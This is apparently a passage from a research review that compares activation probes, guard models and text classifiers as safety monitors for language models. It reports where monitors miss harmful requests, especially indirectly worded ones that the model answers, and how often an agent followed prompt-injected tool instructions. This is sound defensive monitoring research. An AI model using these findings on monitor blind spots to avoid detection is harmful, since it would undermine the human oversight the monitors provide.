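Mishra and colleagues found one clear advantage for activations at the end of the request. When a harmful request came with a persuasive justification, the linear probe's AUC was 11 points higher than the AUC of a linear classifier on sentence embeddings, and the difference was clear in all 15 models. The probe needed 2,000 examples per class for this. Llama Guard 3 also ranked the justified requests almost as well as the plain ones, so a text classifier can learn to recognize harmful requests despite the justification, but the text classifiers trained on these 4,000 examples didn't.

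With the threshold set only on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, the linear probe caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than refusal did, while the sentence-embedding network caught only 3 points more. But at that threshold the probe also flagged 59% of the harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, while the models refused only 4% of them.

Jev, a commercial text classifier from TypeSafe, did much better than all of these systems. It answers typed questions with a probability, and here it received each prompt along with a written definition of harm. Its AUC was 0.90, while no activation probe had an AUC above 0.84, and it caught 66.8% of the harmful prompts at the refusal's false-alarm rate. The text therefore contained more evidence of harm than the probes extracted, which is consistent with the information argument. Jev's size and training data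 are unknown, and every prompt requires a paid call, so it isn't a fair competitor on cost.

The study includes no attention probes, which had much lower error rates than linear probes in the Gemini study by Kramár and colleagues. It also includes no probes that combine activations from many tokens, so all 38 probes could have missed a signal spread over the whole request.

### Requests that the model answers

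A probe that catches only as many harmful prompts as the model refuses could still be valuable if it catches different ones. Suppose a model refuses 320 of 1,000 harmful prompts and a probe also flags 320. The probe adds nothing if these are the same 320 prompts, but if its flags are independent of the refusals, it catches about 218 of the 680 prompts that the model answers.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* measures recall separately on refused and answered requests. The study uses 647 harmful requests, each in three versions that differ in how openly they state their aim. Given eight attempts at each version, Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the most explicit versions and 340 of the least explicit ones at least once. The table shows how well seven monitors did on the least explicit versions, with each monitor's threshold set so that 1% of ordinary conversations trigger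 a false alarm.

| Monitor | AUC | Recall, refused requests | Recall, answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Every monitor did better on the requests that the model refused. The linear probe caught about 277 requests, but the model refused about 206 of them anyway. Of the requests that the model answered, the probe caught about 71 and gpt-oss-safeguard caught about 187, even though the probe's AUC was 5 points higher.

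The likely reason is that the model and the monitors depend on the same cue. When the wording is less explicit, the harm signal in Gemma's activations is weaker, and Gemma is more likely to answer. A probe that uses this signal misses the same requests. Text guards also flagged fewer of the indirect versions, so reading text instead of activations does not avoid the problem.

Combining monitors helped little. When each monitor's threshold was set for 1% false alarms, the best pair raised the false-alarm rate to 1.8%, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone did nearly as well at that rate. When the study held total false alarms at 1%, only one of the 21 possible pairs beat the best single monitor, and only when the two scores were averaged.

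These results don't establish that text is a better input for a classifier than activations, because the probes learned from 3,000 prompts, while the guards had much more training and gpt-oss-safeguard has 120 billion parameters. The matched baseline would be a text classifier trained on the same 3,000 prompts. The results support reporting recall on answered requests, because those are the harmful requests that the model's refusals don't already stop.

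### Predicting an agent's next action

In agent security, a probe may have to predict what the monitored model will do. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) tests this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a tool's output can contain malicious instructions. The main experiment uses a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent in 280 cases, 40 without an attack and 240 with one. The agent followed the malicious instructions in 141 of the 240.

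A probe trained to separate the 141 unsafe cases from all the others mostly learned to detect attacks. It ranked every case with a failed attack above every case with no attack (AUC 1.000). But its AUC was 0.672 when it used only activations from before the agent's action to predict which attacks would succeed.

Sinha then trained new classifiers on the 240 attacked cases alone.

| Classifier | AUC, ordinary cross-validation | AUC, cases grouped by user task |
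|---|---|---|
| Logistic activation probe | 0.853 | 0.795 |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.855 | 0.780 |
| Naive Bayes on the text | 0.793 | 0.673 |

Naive Bayes is a simpler text classifier that treats words as independent of each other. If it had been the only text baseline, the probe would have shown a significant gain of 5.9 points (95% interval 0.3 to 11.4). The gain disappears when TF-IDF is the baseline.

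Many of the 240 cases share a user task and differ only in the injected instructions. Grouping them by task lowers every score and widens the intervals. The probe scores 0.3 points below word counts in the ordinary test (interval for the difference: −5.4 to +5.0) and 0.7 points above them in a grouped test (−9.7 to +11.1). These results show no advantage for activations, but the intervals are far too wide to show that the two methods are equal.

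On a second model, Mistral-7B, word counts scored higher than the probe in ordinary cross-validation (0.945 vs. 0.896) but lower with grouped tasks (0.806 vs. 0.856). On a third, OLMo-2-7B, both methods scored 0.905 with grouped tasks. On the Qwen agent, neither method would be a practical alarm yet. To catch 90% of the unsafe cases, the probe would flag 34% of the attacked but safe ones, and word counts would flag 39%.

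Activations had a clearer lead at detecting whether an attack was present, with an AUC of 1.000 compared with 0.908 for the best trained text classifier. But when Sinha asked the Qwen model to rate how likely the text was to contain an attack, its ratings had an AUC of 0.985. The same model was poor at predicting whether it would comply, with an AUC of 0.615.

### Sparse autoencoders and stronger ordinary probes

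When a paper claims that a new way of reading activations is better than an ordinary probe, the ordinary probe is the baseline and should get as much care as the new method. One such method uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. If each number stands for one concept, a probe trained on these numbers might learn from fewer or noisier labels.

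Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse-autoencoder probes improve on ordinary classifiers across 113 classification datasets, most of them unrelated to safety. For each dataset, they trained five ordinary kinds of classifier on the activations, picked the one with the best validation AUC and measured its test AUC. They then repeated the selection with sparse-autoencoder probes among the candidates. The difference between the two test AUCs measures how much the probes add to the ordinary classifiers.

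When training data was plentiful and balanced, a sparse-autoencoder probe was selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, but the average test AUC fell slightly. These probes brought no average improvement when labels were scarce or classes were imbalanced. In direct comparisons, they also did no better than ordinary logistic regression when labels were wrong or the test data was shifted.

Kantamneni and colleagues first compared sparse-autoencoder probes with ordinary probes using only the last token of each text. The sparse-autoencoder probes beat the ordinary baseline on 2.2% of the datasets. That share rose to 19.6% when they used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, while the ordinary probes still read only the last token. It fell to 8.7% after the researchers added an ordinary attention probe, which can also use the whole text, so more than half of the apparent improvement had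 come from reading more tokens.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) reports better results for sparse autoencoders. On activations from a version of GPT-4o, probes that used each autoencoder feature's highest value over the text generally beat ordinary probes on the last token. Taking the highest value of each raw activation did not improve the ordinary probes. But the comparison didn't include an attention probe, so some of the gain may again come from reading the whole text. The autoencoder also took about 144 billion tokens to train, which is a lot of training for an operator who doesn't already have one.

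### Asking the model as a baseline

Developers who have access to a model's activations can usually also ask the model to classify a text directly. For example, Tillman and Mossing asked GPT-4o whether a text contained harassment and used the difference between its raw scores for "Yes" and "No" as the classifier's score. This zero-shot baseline needs no labelled examples, so labelling data to train a probe is only worthwhile if the probe beats the baseline.

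They compared the two approaches on harassment, violence, the sentiment of film reviews and false answers to factual questions. The zero-shot baseline was strong, but probes could beat it with enough labels. The probes' advantage was largest in detecting false answers the model itself had given. Adding up to 32 labelled examples to the prompt didn't help, and on harassment and violence it tended to make the model's answers worse.

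The method that needed the fewest labels combined prompting and probing. Tillman and Mossing asked the model the question, then trained a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt instead of using the model's answer. This takes about as much compute as the zero-shot baseline because the model has to process the text a second time. A probe on the original activations doesn't need that second pass, so papers should report the two kinds of probe separately.

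The zero-shot scores are probably too low, as Tillman and Mossing acknowledge. They put little effort into wording the questions and didn't let the model reason before it answered. They also didn't compare their probes with a fine-tuned guard. They mention, without giving scores, that a much smaller moderation model, trained on more data, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods on harassment and violence.

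### Cost and the settings where probes win

A probe that ties with a text classifier may be the better choice because it takes so little compute to run. Gao measured the delay from saving one layer's activations in a 7-billion-parameter model. The delay was too small to detect for single requests and 0.067% for batches of eight. These figures don't include the probe's own calculation, but a linear probe needs only one multiplication per activation value, whereas a sentence-embedding classifier has to run a separate encoder.

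Activations also improved recall at strict false-alarm limits in two of the settings that Gao audited. The larger gain, on high-stakes inputs, was over a baseline that used only words, so a stronger text classifier might remove part of it. The gain in predicting refusals is harder to dismiss because that baseline also included forecasts from a separate 14-billion-parameter language model. Running that model takes far more compute than reading activations, which makes the probe's lead more valuable to an operator with limited compute.

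Probes are most useful when the label concerns the monitored model itself. For example, whether GPT-4o will answer an obscure question correctly depends on what it has learned, and there is no practical way for a small text classifier to predict that from the question. When the label is whether the request itself is harmful, the text contains all the information a classifier needs, so a probe is worth using only if it costs less or performs better than a strong text baseline.
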